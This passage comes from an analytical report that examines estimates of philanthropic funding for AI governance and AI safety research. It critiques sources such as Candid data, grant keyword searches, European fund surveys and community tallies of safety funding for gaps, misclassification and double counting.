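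Candid's sources may also change. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2026) reported in February that Candid had laid off 42 people, about a fifth of its staff, and would focus on collecting data beyond what the federal government provides.

### A Candid-based total that separates governance

Harris and Deb (2024), in *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, used Candid's Foundation Directory to estimate that US private foundations granted more than $300 million to AI programmes from 2018 to 2023. They put roughly a third of this under AI governance and policy, about $100 million in total, or $17 million a year.

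Harris and Deb assigned the categories themselves. Besides governance, these were medicine and science, ethics, climate change, education, fairness and inclusion, and safety and existential risk. Their governance figure therefore leaves out most ethics work, but it includes policy work that isn't research. In a footnote they call the result "a rough approximation of a floor on funding" and warn of gaps in the database, late reports and grants that fit several categories. They also left out direct corporate giving.

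The floor is probably far below the true figure. Open Philanthropy's three general awards to CSET between 2019 and 2021 total $101.9 million, as much as the whole governance third. Even on the slower schedule, in which the money lasts through 2025, CSET would have used about $70 million of it by the end of 2023. That would leave $30 million over six years for every other governance grant by a US private foundation. More likely, much of Open Philanthropy's money is missing from the total, because a good part of it passes through a public charity, which a count of private foundations would leave out. Harris and Deb also published in September 2024, before Candid expected its data for 2022 or 2023 to be complete.

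The overall total also looks low. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023) describes two commitments by Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy: $125 million for AI research and $148 million for a programme that helps postdoctoral fellows apply AI to science. Together they nearly equal Harris and Deb's figure for all foundations, although the payments may run past 2023 or come from bodies the count excludes.

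*AI with Purpose* (Smith Arrillaga, Grundhoefer and Im, 2025), a Center for Effective Philanthropy report published a year later, repeats the estimate without its caveats. It states that foundations allocated "an estimated $300 million", with a third "earmarked" for governance and policy. Harris and Deb had written "more than", and the foundations had not earmarked anything under that heading. The report cites Harris and Deb as its source, Deb's employer Omidyar Network helped pay for it, and Deb sat on its advisory group, so it does not independently confirm their estimate.

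### Herzog's five sources

The Indiana project had a much wider aim. In *AIMS Philanthropy Project*, Herzog, Naik and Khan (2021) set out to build a public website showing how much philanthropic money went to AI, machine learning and data science (AIMS), and for what purposes. They classified the money by technology, so they had no category for governance.

| Source | What they counted | Amount |
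|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Grants since 2012 | $166.97 million |
| Rockefeller Foundation | Grants since 2014 | $56.42 million |
| Chronicle of Philanthropy | Gifts reported in news articles | $2.22 billion |
| GuideStar | Yearly budgets of 188 nonprofits | $121.46 million |
| Google AI for Social Good | 20 awards | $25 million |

These amounts add up to about $2.59 billion, slightly more than the stated total of $2.578 billion. The Chronicle data account for 86 percent of the money. Herzog and colleagues did not break the total down by year, so none of it can be used in a yearly series without further work.

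#### Open Philanthropy

Herzog and colleagues started from the funder's own labels. The focus area for risks from advanced AI contained $128.01 million, or 12 percent of all the money in a database of 879 grants. They then searched recipients' names and grant descriptions for phrases such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "data science", and checked some grantees' websites by hand. This added $38.96 million from other focus areas. (The six amounts they list for those areas come to $38.86 million, so one of them is probably slightly off.)

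The keyword search mostly found grants for things other than governance. Land use reform, farm animal welfare and scientific research account for $9.6 million of the extra money, and in grants of that kind AI or data science is nearly always a tool. The largest line, $13.85 million under global catastrophic risks, could be mainly the 2018 package for the Future of Humanity Institute. Muehlhauser thought less than 35 percent of that package was for governance.

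Most of the governance money was already in the focus area before the keyword search. CSET's $55 million is larger than any line the keyword search added, so it is almost certainly in the focus area's $128.01 million, along with OpenAI's $30 million. The two grants make up two-thirds of that total. Applying Muehlhauser's bands and removing the grants on his list that the funder filed elsewhere gives roughly $64 million to $88 million for governance.

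Without CSET and OpenAI, about $43 million remains in the focus area, and only $4 million to $9 million of it went to governance. The rest includes a good deal of technical work, such as Open Philanthropy's fellowships for doctoral students in AI. A count repeated now would also include the 2021 and 2022 fellowship classes, which Open Philanthropy records at $1 million and $1.84 million.

#### Rockefeller

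The Rockefeller result is hard to use because its subtotals exceed the reported total. Herzog and colleagues report $19.93 million in the foundation's "Data & Technology" area and $36.48 million in AIMS grants from other areas. But the breakdown of that $36.48 million includes $68.99 million for food and $66.00 million for Co-Impact, each more than the foundation's entire AIMS total. The ten largest subtotals add up to $398 million.

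The subtotals probably cover all grants in each area, including those unrelated to AI. Elsewhere, the project lists Data & Technology at $20.28 million, or 4 percent of the foundation's giving, which implies a total of about $500 million. All the listed subtotals plus Data & Technology come to $434 million, close enough to that total to be consistent with this explanation.

If so, the $56.42 million may be an accurate total for what the search found, but it is of little use for estimating spending on AI. Only two of the 674 grants contained both "artificial" and "intelligence", and three contained both "machine" and "learning", while 99 contained "data" or "technology". Even if both of the "artificial intelligence" grants were for governance, they would be a tiny part of the result.

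#### The Chronicle of Philanthropy

The $2.22 billion comes from news about donations, which Herzog and colleagues found by searching an archive of more than 15,000 articles. They recorded each donor, recipient, purpose and amount. Their list has 47 donors, and the nine largest that they name gave $1.56 billion.

The second-largest gift, $300 million from the Knight Foundation with "Support Local Journalism" listed as the recipient, was clearly included by mistake. The amounts for the project's eleven categories add up to only $1.91 billion, about $0.3 billion less than the stated total, possibly because the total includes this gift but none of the categories do.

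The large gifts that do concern computing went mainly to building the field. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) reports that Stephen Schwarzman's $350 million established a college of computing at MIT and that Paul Allen's $125 million endowed the AI research institute he had founded. Together with the Knight money, these two gifts make up 35 percent of the $2.22 billion.

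The nine largest recipients that Herzog and colleagues name received $1.5 billion, and none of them is a governance organisation. Some of the money may still have reached governance or ethics scholars at universities. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation separately paid $500,000 in 2020 for a programme on the social and ethical responsibilities of computing at MIT's new college.

A search of gift news will over-represent AI development whatever keywords it uses, because reporters write about big donations, and many of Open Philanthropy's governance grants in 2020 were for well under $1 million. The gifts that get headlines also come from billionaires with technology fortunes. The Chronicle of Philanthropy found in 2023 that these donors tended to back projects that stress AI's benefits, while foundations without technology money looked more at its dangers.

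#### GuideStar

GuideStar was the only Candid product in the project, and Herzog and colleagues used it to find recipients instead of grants. They searched profiles of more than 2.7 million organisations for pairs of words, first requiring both words and then accepting either. The same searches in the other two text sources show how much the wording matters:

| Words searched | Rockefeller grants | Chronicle articles | GuideStar organisations |
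|---|---|---|---|
| artificial *and* intelligence | 2 | 146 | 315 |
| machine *and* learning | 3 | 107 | 9,094 |
| data *and* science | not searched | 428 | 5,907 |
| artificial *or* intelligence | 5 | 462 | 1,699 |
| machine *or* learning | 20 | 3,646 | 272,385 |
| data *or* science | not searched | 4,737 | 107,653 |

About one organisation in ten matched "machine" or "learning", presumably because schools and charities often write about learning. Even the stricter search found 9,094 nonprofits, far more than could plausibly work on machine learning. The tool may have matched the two words anywhere in a profile.

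Herzog and colleagues narrowed these results to 188 relevant organisations, of which they classed 74 percent as working on AI, 19 percent on data science and 8 percent on machine learning. They don't give the rule they used. The $121.46 million is the combined annual budget of the organisations that reported one, and many did not.

Nonprofits' budgets don't measure gifts alone, since they can also include fees and government contracts. If a nonprofit is funded by grants, the project may already have counted that money as gifts from donors. Open Philanthropy's grants to an AI nonprofit, for example, would be counted twice in the $2.58 billion. The same could happen with some of the Google winners, since seven of the 20 are American nonprofits with GuideStar profiles. The winners' projects used AI for purposes such as crisis counselling and forest protection, so none of that $25 million is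 for governance.

This search would also miss most of the institutions that do governance research. CSET and the Berkman Klein Center have no profiles of their own because they are part of Georgetown and Harvard. A defence think tank with a large AI programme may not mention AI in its mission statement. Counting organisations works best for small groups founded to work on the subject, which were rare before 2021.

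Across the five sources, the only governance funding large enough to identify is Open Philanthropy's $64 million to $88 million, about 3 percent of the $2.58 billion. A few smaller gifts in the Chronicle's list might raise that share slightly.

### Sorting one funder's AI grants

Grants from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation are harder to sort with a keyword search, because the foundation funds both the use of AI and the study of its effects. In 2021 it committed $40 million to help nonprofits use AI and data, and it also funds work on AI policy. The foundation's *Our Grants* lists every award with a one-line purpose, including about 125 from 2022.

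Of these, 22 have "AI" or "artificial intelligence" as separate words in the purpose or the recipient's name. They total $10.1 million. Sorting them by purpose gives this result:

| Kind of work | Grants | Amount | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI used as a tool | 9 | $3.64 million | 36% | AI to improve vaccination in Nigeria |
| Governance | 5 | $2.95 million | 29% | Policy frameworks at the Carnegie Endowment |
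| Ethics and rights | 5 | $2.09 million | 21% | Public debate on the ethics of AI |
| AI education | 3 | $1.45 million | 14% | Closing gaps in AI literacy |
| Technical research on AI | 0 | 0 | 0% | None |

More than two-thirds of the money found by a simple search is for something other than governance. The 29 percent counted as governance is a generous estimate, since half of it is a single $1.5 million grant to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence for "policy and education work".

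Classifying some grants differently could raise the share. The foundation gave UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, $926,713 for "harnessing the power of AI to promote equal opportunities". That wording suggests using AI as a tool, but a year later the foundation gave UNESCO $1.44 million "to promote ethical governance of AI". If the earlier grant was also for governance, the share rises from 29 to 38 percent. Harris and Deb's estimate of one third falls within this range, though one foundation's grants in one year can't confirm a national estimate.

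Adding Herzog and colleagues' other two phrases, "machine learning" and "data science", makes the results worse. The search then returns three more grants totaling $1.2 million, including $1 million for the American Red Cross. All three recipients use these methods in their own services.

#### Governance grants that the search misses

The foundation's list also contains governance grants whose descriptions lack the expected words. In 2022 it gave CSET $500,000 for talent development and the "protection of democratic ideals in the cybersecurity and policy space", which any search for AI will miss. It gave the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that publishes principles and data on AI policy, $1 million for "global policy.ai and global indicators work", which a search will miss if it treats "policy.ai" as one word.

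With these two, the foundation's governance grants for 2022 come to $4.45 million. The table compares four ways of looking for them:

| Method | Grants selected | Amount | Governance share of the amount | Share of governance money found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "artificial intelligence" only | 4 | $2.25 million | 71% | 36% |
| "AI" or "artificial intelligence" | 22 | $10.13 million | 29% | 66% |
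| The same plus "machine learning" and "data science" | 25 | $11.33 million | 26% | 66% |
| The foundation's "Emergent AI" focus area | 15 | $9.78 million | 44% | 98% |

Searching for the full phrase "artificial intelligence" gives the cleanest list, but it misses almost two-thirds of the money, including a $1 million grant whose purpose is described using "AI". Adding the abbreviation finds much more governance work, but also brings in all the tools and school programmes. Matching the letters "ai" anywhere in the text would be worse still, because it would select every grant that mentions training or sustainability.

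The focus area does better than any of the searches here because the foundation's staff knew what each grant was for. It misses only $100,000 for a code of conduct on AI in medicine, which the foundation files under health. Four other grants in the focus area, to the Brookings Institution, the UN technology envoy's office, the Institute for Security and Technology and an Aspen Institute policy programme, may have included governance work not mentioned in their one-line purposes, so the comparison may understate the focus area's advantage.

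Labels can also be misleading. The foundation files $500,000 for Room to Read, which promotes children's literacy and girls' education, under "AI Fluency", and a 2021 grant for games in children's hospitals under "Emergent AI". Anyone who counted every focus area with "AI" in its name would include both.

Keyword searches would also miss some grants from 2023. The foundation gave CSET another $500,000 for a project on "Foresight on Emerging Tech", and gave The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, $170,000 for the fifth Athens Roundtable. Neither purpose mentions AI. A $300,000 grant to the Center for Democracy & Technology for its "AI Governance Lab" is clearly relevant, but a search for "artificial intelligence" would miss it because the purpose uses the abbreviation.

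Searching by recipient would catch all of these. It also shows what CSET's own announcements left unclear, that the McGovern Foundation gave the center $250,000 in 2021, $500,000 in 2022 and $500,000 in 2023. The 2021 grant was for "the CyberAI Project", which a search for "AI" as a separate word would also miss. But a compiler who searches by recipient has to know the names in advance and remove their grants for other work. For example, Access Now, a digital rights group that also works on AI, received $500,000 from the foundation in 2022 for "climate and digital rights".

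## Surveys of funders and grantees in Europe

Keyword searches work badly on European foundations because few of them use the words "artificial intelligence" for the work they fund. A researcher can instead ask the foundations, and the groups they pay, what the money is for. The European AI & Society Fund, called the European AI Fund until 2023, did this in 2021 and 2023. Foundations have pooled money in the fund since 2020, and it makes grants to civil society organisations that want to influence AI policy in Europe, from digital rights campaigners to patients' groups. Its two studies cover well who pays for this work and how insecure the funding is, but they contain very few amounts.

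### Who answered the questions

For the European AI Fund's *How to fund public interest work around AI in Europe?* (2021), the consultant Julia Reinhardt interviewed staff of 14 foundations, four in the United States and ten in Europe, in June and July 2021. Three of the ten European foundations mostly receive grants, which leaves seven European funders. She asked when each foundation had started to work on AI, which groups it supported, and what staff and budget it had.

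The European AI & Society Fund's *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023) covered grantees as well as funders. In a voluntary, confidential survey in February 2023, the fund asked the groups it supported about their finances. Reinhardt interviewed 11 European foundations and a programme manager at the MacArthur Foundation in the United States. According to the text, the fund's staff also looked up public information on 32 other organisations, but the footnote lists only 30, and one of them, Porticus, was already contributing to the fund.

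By June 2023 the fund had 14 partner foundations and was supporting 30 organisations. These grantees named 41 philanthropic funders that already gave them money. Two-thirds of the grantees also received money from at least one of the partner foundations. The grantees relied most on the Open Society Foundations, the Robert Bosch Foundation and Luminate, especially for core funding. Several were worried because some of these foundations were reviewing their strategies. Many expected to cut back their AI work sharply, or stop it, if no new grant followed.

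The 41 funders include everyone who funds the organisations for any purpose, not only those who fund AI work. A group that campaigns on health or migration can have several donors who have never funded anything related to AI. Few funders explicitly addressed the grantees' AI work, and most came to it through programmes on democracy, human rights or social justice.

Interviews with funders showed the same pattern. In 2021, none of the European foundations used "AI" in a programme title. The Schöpflin Foundation in Germany put its AI grants under "Economy & Democracy", and the Sigrid Rausing Trust in Britain put them under human rights. In 2023, few funders in the larger group used the term. As with Ford's "Technology" topic, searching programme names would miss nearly all of this money, and counting whole programmes would include much work on press freedom and civil liberties.

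### The few amounts

Reinhardt found that the European foundations typically had €1 million to €3 million a year for this area, and the American ones $3 million to $14 million. Multiplying the European range by the seven funders gives €7 million to €21 million a year. That total would cover all their work on technology and society, and the interview results don't include the share for AI.

The American range shows why multiplying in this way is risky. Open Philanthropy was one of the four American funders, and its 2021 awards to CSET alone totaled $46.9 million, more than three times the top of the range. The interviewees probably described a normal year's budget, and most of that money came from an award approved after the interviews. Interviews are likely to miss large one-off grants, which account for much of the money in this field.

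The only euro amounts in the text of the 2023 review are for public money, so they don't belong in an estimate of philanthropic spending. The European Union had opened a €16 million funding call with a minimum grant of €75,000 and divided the money among five priorities, including fundamental rights in the digital age.

The review is more useful on the trend. The MacArthur interviewee described two surges in American funding, one around 2017 and one after the racial justice protests of 2020. Since then, the interviewee said, funding had changed little and hardly any new funders had appeared. Five months later, MacArthur and nine other foundations announced their $200 million for AI in the public interest. If the interviewee was right, the lack of growth beforehand is another reason to think most of the $200 million was existing money.

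### Why the answers don't add up to a total

The fund did not prescribe a format for the survey, to spare small organisations the work, and it warned that the data are hard to compare. One group might report its whole budget and another only its AI project. Grantees also feared that disclosing their finances would hurt their chances of getting grants, so the fund promised not to share their answers, even with its own partners. As a result, nobody outside the fund can check the answers against the funders' records.

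Only existing grantees answered the survey, so it has no data on the finances of the groups the fund turned away. In the fund's 2022 call, 143 organisations applied and 14 received grants. In 2023, 159 applied for small project grants, and the fund could afford seven.

The foundations that gave interviews were not a random sample either. Many did not reply to the fund, and those that did were probably more interested in technology than the rest. The interviews also partly served to recruit members, since Reinhardt asked each foundation in 2021 whether it could imagine joining the fund. Limelight, Adessium and MacArthur, which she interviewed that year, had all joined by the end of 2023. A foundation that is considering membership may overstate its interest in AI.

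Comparing the two rounds is also hard, because only four European foundations took part in both: Schöpflin, the Sigrid Rausing Trust, the Swiss Mercator foundation and Germany's Zeit-Stiftung. The 2021 study left out wealthy individuals and companies.

### How much of the money is for research

The European AI Fund's annual reports contain the euro amounts that its two studies lack. Its *Annual Report August 2020* (2021) lists €1.55 million for 16 organisations to build up their policy and advocacy work. Another six projects shared €0.26 million for research on how governments had used technology against Covid-19. *Announcing our funding strategy for 2022* set out a plan to expand into research, but the 14 organisations the fund took on that November again received policy and advocacy grants.

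By the end of 2023 the awards totalled €5.89 million, the sum of the Covid-19 projects and the amounts for 38 organisations in the European AI & Society Fund's *Annual report 2023* (2024). Some of those grants run into late 2024. The table shows the research under a strict and a generous definition.

| Grants | Amount | Strict count | Generous count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Covid-19 studies (AlgorithmWatch, Ada Lovelace Institute, Tilburg University, Civil Liberties Union for Europe) | €0.18 million | All | All |
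| Two other Covid-19 projects (journalism in the Balkans, a guide to digital infrastructure) | €0.08 million | None | All |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, Algorithm Audit and Eticas, which study or audit AI systems | €0.41 million | None | All |
| Five advocacy groups whose 2021 plans included studies | €1.08 million | None | Half |
| The other 30 organisations | €4.13 million | None | None |
| Total counted as research | | €0.18 million (3%) | €1.22 million (21%) |

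The half counted in the generous column is a guess, because advocacy groups rarely separate the cost of a report from the cost of the campaign around it. European Digital Rights, for example, used part of its grant to commission research on AI and bias and part to lobby on the EU's AI Act. Even €1.22 million over three years is about a tenth of what CSET had available in a single year. Under Muehlhauser's broad definition of governance work, which includes influence on policy, nearly all of the €5.89 million would count.

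Reinhardt noted that private funders pay for much less academic research in Europe than in the United States, because universities are financed differently. The low research share therefore does not mean that Europe has little AI governance research, and comparing philanthropic totals will make European research look smaller than it is.

### Ford's $350,000 and the pooled fund

The Ford Foundation approved $250,000 in core support for the fund in May 2023 and added $100,000 in August 2024. Ford's database lists the full $350,000 with an approval date of May 2023, so copying that entry overstates the 2023 figure by $100,000. The database lists the recipient as the Network of European Foundations, the Brussels association that hosts the fund.

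The fund's accounts show €113,847 from Ford in 2023, or about $125,000 at $1.10 to the euro. This is half of the May grant, so the other half probably arrived later.

The fund pools Ford's money with other donors' money, so nobody can trace it to a particular grantee. Grants to organisations made up 77 percent of the fund's spending in 2023, and most of the rest went on staff, administration, training and events. If the fund spends Ford's $350,000 in the same proportions, about $269,000 of it goes to groups such as European Digital Rights, and the fund lists those grants too. Adding Ford's database to the fund's list would then count that $269,000 twice, giving $619,000 for a gift of $350,000.

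The same mistake with all the donors would roughly double the total:

| What a compiler might count for 2023 | Amount |
|---|---|
| New contributions from foundations | €1.85 million |
| Grants the fund paid | €1.80 million |
| Contributions and grants added together | €3.65 million |
| "Total income" in the accounts, with €2.17 million left over from 2022 | €4.02 million |
| Total income and grants added together | €5.82 million |

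The fund's grants are the better figure for research, because its list names the recipients, so a compiler can separate studies from campaigns. Contributions to the fund, which totaled more than €7.5 million between 2020 and the end of 2023, are better for measuring philanthropy as a whole because they also cover the fund's running costs.

Other records of the same money are also confusing. Ford had already given the fund $225,000 in an earlier grant, and the Mott Foundation's *European AI Fund* records $250,000 for July 2020 to December 2022. *Strengthening the voice of civil society in debate on AI*, on the King Baudouin Foundation's website, announces the pool's €1.55 million round. Someone compiling totals from announcements could therefore credit the whole round to that foundation, although it contributed €175,000 in 2022 and the same in 2023.

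The fund's grantees can also regrant its money. The European Disability Forum, which the fund awarded €185,600, found that its members had no money for AI work and started a small grants programme for them. If those members report their grants, the same money from Ford could appear in three sets of records.

Each new list the fund publishes includes the earlier awards, so adding the lists together would overstate its grants. Access Now, a digital rights group, is listed with €100,000 in the 2021 report, €133,333 in the European AI & Society Fund's *Annual Report December 2021* (2023) and €242,989 in the report for 2023. Adding the three amounts gives €476,322, almost twice the true amount. Two other grantees changed their names between the lists, so a program that removes duplicates by name would treat them as new.

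Correcting for double counting can also remove too much. Two-thirds of the grantees received money directly from a partner foundation, separate from that foundation's contribution to the pooled fund. If Luminate paid both the fund and one of the fund's grantees, a total of donors' spending should include both payments and exclude only the fund's own grant to the grantee.

### British trusts and universities

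The best public source on British foundations is the data that funders publish through 360Giving. By March 2024, 275 funders were sharing records of more than a million grants worth £265 billion (360Giving, 2024). Anyone can search the records for free with 360Giving's GrantNav. The funders include government departments as well as charitable trusts, so researchers have to filter by funder before treating any total as philanthropy.

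The charity's founder explained in *2022 Shirley Lecture Speech by Fran Perrin* (2022) that it was meant to help grantmakers and charities, who lacked "universal current information about who is spending on what". Open data has helped where funders take part. Someone compiling estimates can look up a think tank or university by name and find grants from British trusts that American databases may not have.

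The data are much less useful for finding AI governance funding. A common format makes amounts, dates and recipients comparable, but each funder writes its own grant descriptions. The Sigrid Rausing Trust usually supports everything a grantee does, so the record of such a grant may not mention AI even when the group works on it. Grants to university centres can also be hard to identify, as with CSET at Georgetown, because the record may list the whole university as the recipient and the description may not name the centre.

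The largest known grants for this work in Britain also came from abroad. Open Philanthropy's 2018 package for the Future of Humanity Institute would be in the British data only if the American funder, or the charity that paid the money, chose to publish it there. The same is true of the €0.85 million that the European fund had awarded from Brussels to six British organisations by the end of 2023.

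Sorting by country does not fully solve this either. A research centre at Coventry University, in England, shares a €175,000 digital farming grant with two environmental and food rights groups, and the fund lists all three as located in Belgium.

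## Community totals for AI safety funding, 2014 to 2024

The most quoted totals for this field come from members of the effective altruism movement. The best known are Farquhar's $9 million for 2017, $40 million for 2019, $10 million to $50 million for 2020, and about $80 million from three funds in 2023. All are totals for "AI safety" and don't list governance separately. Each compiler also counted different money, so part of the apparent growth is an artefact. But much of the money comes from a few very large grants whose purposes are on record, so one can still estimate roughly how much governance funding some of the totals include.

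### The estimates for 2019 and 2020

The $40 million comes from 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?*, in which Benjamin Todd estimated what the movement's donors gave to each cause. He put the total at $416 million a year, with 10 percent for "potential risks from AI". Because Open Philanthropy's grants are irregular and often run for three years or more, he averaged the awards in its database from 2017 to 2019, and he made minor adjustments. For other donors to long-term causes and to the movement itself, he guessed $30 million a year, based on the medium-sized donors he knew about, and divided it among the causes based on his impressions. He left out donors who didn't explicitly give as part of effective altruism, so his figure excludes the Harvard and MIT fund.

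Open Philanthropy's grants of $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 and $55 million to CSET in 2019 average $28.3 million a year over the three years, or 71 percent of Todd's total. By Muehlhauser's bands, $20.0 million to $27.3 million of that yearly amount was for governance. So at least half of Todd's total, the best-known figure for AI safety in 2019, was probably for governance, in the funder's broad sense of the word.

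Averaging over three years is accurate for OpenAI, whose grant ran for three years at $10 million a year. It overstates annual funding for CSET, whose grant ran for five years. The average counts $18.3 million a year for CSET, but spreading the grant evenly over its term gives $11 million. Correcting this alone would lower Todd's total from $40 million to about $33 million.

The same post also gives a figure of $83 million for AI, which is easily mistaken for the funding total. It combines the $40 million of funding with $43 million for the labour of 430 people, valued at $100,000 each. Todd called the value of a year's labour a total guess that could be off by a factor of ten, and asked readers to treat all the figures as "extremely rough estimates".

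Writers who cite the number tend to omit these caveats. In *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, Stephen McAleese writes that effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019, although the figure is a three-year average of awards, not one year's spending. He lists it right after Farquhar's $9 million for 2017, which makes it look as if funding more than quadrupled in two years. But the OpenAI grant covered both years, and only the 2019 figure includes it, because Farquhar made his forecast in February 2017, a month before the grant.

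According to McAleese, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that between $10 million and $50 million went to reducing AI risk in 2020. The book came out that year, so Ord can't have had complete records for it. Todd's estimate for 2019 fits this range, but an estimate a quarter of the size would too, so the range does little to confirm or correct Todd's.

### McAleese's tally of grant databases

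McAleese published his own tally in 2023 and updated it in January 2025 with data for 2024. He counted only work on reducing risks from advanced AI, such as human extinction, and excluded concerns about the labour market, fairness, privacy, ethics and disinformation. His tally therefore omits nearly everything paid for by the Harvard and MIT fund, the European pooled fund and the ten foundations of 2023.

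He added up the AI safety grants listed in the databases of Open Philanthropy and several smaller funds. To avoid counting money twice, he then subtracted Open Philanthropy's gifts to the Long-Term Future Fund, which passes donations on as small grants, with a median of $25,000 for AI safety. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40 percent of that fund's money in 2022 and $3.1 million in 2023.

The chart in McAleese's post mainly covers the large funds, and he estimates other sources separately. His figures for 2023 are as follows:

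| Source | 2023 | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $46 million | Philanthropy |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30 million | Philanthropy |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $4.3 million | Philanthropy |
| Members of Giving What We Can, who pledge a tenth of their income | $1 million | Philanthropy |
| Other individual donors | At least $1 million | Philanthropy |
| Safety teams at four companies | $32 million | Companies |
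| Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | $10 million | Companies |
| OpenAI's grants for outside researchers | $10 million | Company |
| University research | $11 million | Mostly the US government |
| Total | $145.3 million | |

Philanthropy supplied $82.3 million of this total, or 57 percent. The two company grant programmes were announced in October and December 2023, so little of that $20 million can have reached researchers before 2024. A reader who shared a similar table under the post initially gave a total of $169 million, then changed it to $189 million after someone checked the addition.

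Some double counting probably remains. The Long-Term Future Fund also receives money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but McAleese mentions subtracting only Open Philanthropy's gifts. Giving What We Can recommends the Long-Term Future Fund to its members, so part of their $1 million is probably counted under that fund too. The university figure includes a $20 million programme of the National Science Foundation, a US government agency, for 2023 and 2024. Open Philanthropy paid $5 million of that, which may also be in its own total. None of these overlaps would change the philanthropic figure by more than a few million dollars.

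#### The two smaller funds

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provides most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money. McAleese puts the fund's AI safety grants at about $53 million since 2019, so the $30 million for 2023 was more than half of the total. The total also includes Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme funded mainly by Tallinn, which planned to distribute $5 million in its first round.

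The fund's grants may overlap with those of the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that ran the Musk grant round and has Tallinn on its board. A commenter on McAleese's post wrote that the institute had contributed to the fund's rounds in the past. McAleese names the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, FAR AI, Ought and Redwood Research among the fund's grantees in 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) also lists all four, with grants worth $4.1 million. Where both lists give an amount, as for the evaluations team, the amounts differ, so these may well be separate gifts. However, adding the two lists together without checking these entries could count some grants twice.

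For the Long-Term Future Fund, McAleese took its total grants in 2023, $6.67 million, and assumed that two-thirds went to AI safety. Such a total can be imprecise, even in the fund's own accounts. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers January 2022 to April 2023 and gives $13.0 million as the amount recommended, $12.16 million as the amount paid, and $12.6 million in the heading. Of the 327 grantees, 52 asked the fund not to report on their grants publicly. The total includes their $1.41 million, but nobody outside the fund can divide it between governance and technical work.

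### Governance money inside the Open Philanthropy total

According to McAleese, Open Philanthropy had given about $336 million to AI safety, 12 percent of all its grants. Campos and Schiff put its giving to the field at $330 million by 2023. The agreement suggests the arithmetic is right, but both figures are based on Open Philanthropy's own records, so neither is an independent check on the other.

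The post doesn't list every grant behind the $336 million, but the total almost certainly includes CSET's. In 2021, Herzog and colleagues found $128 million in Open Philanthropy's AI focus area, of which only $43 million was for groups other than CSET and OpenAI. To reach $336 million without CSET, Open Philanthropy would have had to award more than $260 million to other groups in the next few years, but its total for 2023 was $46 million.

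The three general support grants to CSET total $101.9 million, and the grant to OpenAI was $30 million. Together they make up 39 percent of what McAleese counts as Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding. If CSET's renewals had the same governance share as its founding grant, then by Muehlhauser's bands $102 million to $129 million of this money was governance funding, or 30 to 38 percent of McAleese's total. Counting only half of the CSET money as governance research, and the OpenAI grant at the bottom of its band, lowers the estimate to $61 million, or 18 percent.

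All of these shares leave out the funder's other governance grants, so the true share under Muehlhauser's definition is higher. Anyone comparing the $336 million "AI safety" total with a separate governance total would count at least $100 million in both.

McAleese lists five Open Philanthropy grants as examples for 2023, worth $14.2 million in all. The largest, $6.9 million, was 15 percent of Open Philanthropy's AI safety total for the year. It went to Epoch AI, which he describes elsewhere in the post as working on non-technical areas like governance.

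His four examples from the Survival and Flourishing Fund are harder to classify. The Campaign for Responsible AI and AI Impacts together received $591,000 for what looks like advocacy and strategy. Apollo Research and the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team received $1.2 million. Testing models for dangerous abilities is engineering, but the Future of Life Institute describes one aim of the evaluations team as creating metrics "that labs can make commitments around", which is a governance purpose. Some of this work would count as technical AI governance under Reuel and colleagues' definition.

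One reader objected to the label "AI safety", saying that it refers to a branch of research and development and that governance research, policy work and public campaigns belong under a wider heading such as "AI risk mitigation". Under that definition, the title of McAleese's post would refer only to technical work, and a good part of the money in its total would have to be excluded.

### Why the company teams don't belong in a philanthropic total

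The $32 million for company teams is an estimate of what a donor would pay for the same staff at a nonprofit. McAleese guessed the size of each safety team and the typical salary, then roughly doubled the salary to cover taxes, benefits, offices and computing. He chose that multiplier after looking at the tax returns of two nonprofits, whose total expenses were 1.6 and 3.3 times wages.

| Company | Safety team | Cost per person | Cost at the middle of the range |
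|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 5–20 | $400,000 | $5.0 million |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | $600,000 | $7.5 million |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $600,000 | $15.0 million |
| Conjecture | 5–15 | $300,000 | $3.0 million |

The middle values add up to $30.5 million, close to his model's estimate of $32 million (range $19 million to $54 million).

The money came from the companies' investors and customers, so no grant database contains it. Adding it to the $82.3 million from philanthropy would raise that total by 39 percent. It would also make governance's share look smaller, because McAleese counted the companies' safety researchers but made no estimate for their policy staff.

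Grants and company spending are harder to separate in earlier years. Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was a nonprofit, and some of that money may have paid OpenAI's safety researchers. Adding grants to OpenAI to an estimate of its safety team's cost would count any such salaries twice.

McAleese's estimate for universities is even less certain. It ranges from $220,000 to $64 million a year, depending on whether research on related subjects counts. He settled on $1 million a year before adding the National Science Foundation's programme.

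### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened in February 2022 and closed that November, when the exchange went bankrupt. Its AI grants that can be traced by name total $18.7 million. McAleese estimates that its AI grants from February to August came to about $32 million.

The FTX Future Fund (2022) itself provided a third figure in a mid-year update, reporting 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, of which 76, worth $20 million, were for AI. It also broke the grants down by how it had found them. Much of the money went out through more than 100 "regrantors", outsiders to whom the fund gave their own budgets. The staff row below is the total minus the other two rows.

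| Route | All grants | AI grants | AI money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | 60 | $11 million |
| Open call for applications | 69 | 15 | $5 million |
| Fund staff | 25 | 1 | About $4 million |
| Total | 262 | 76 | $20 million |

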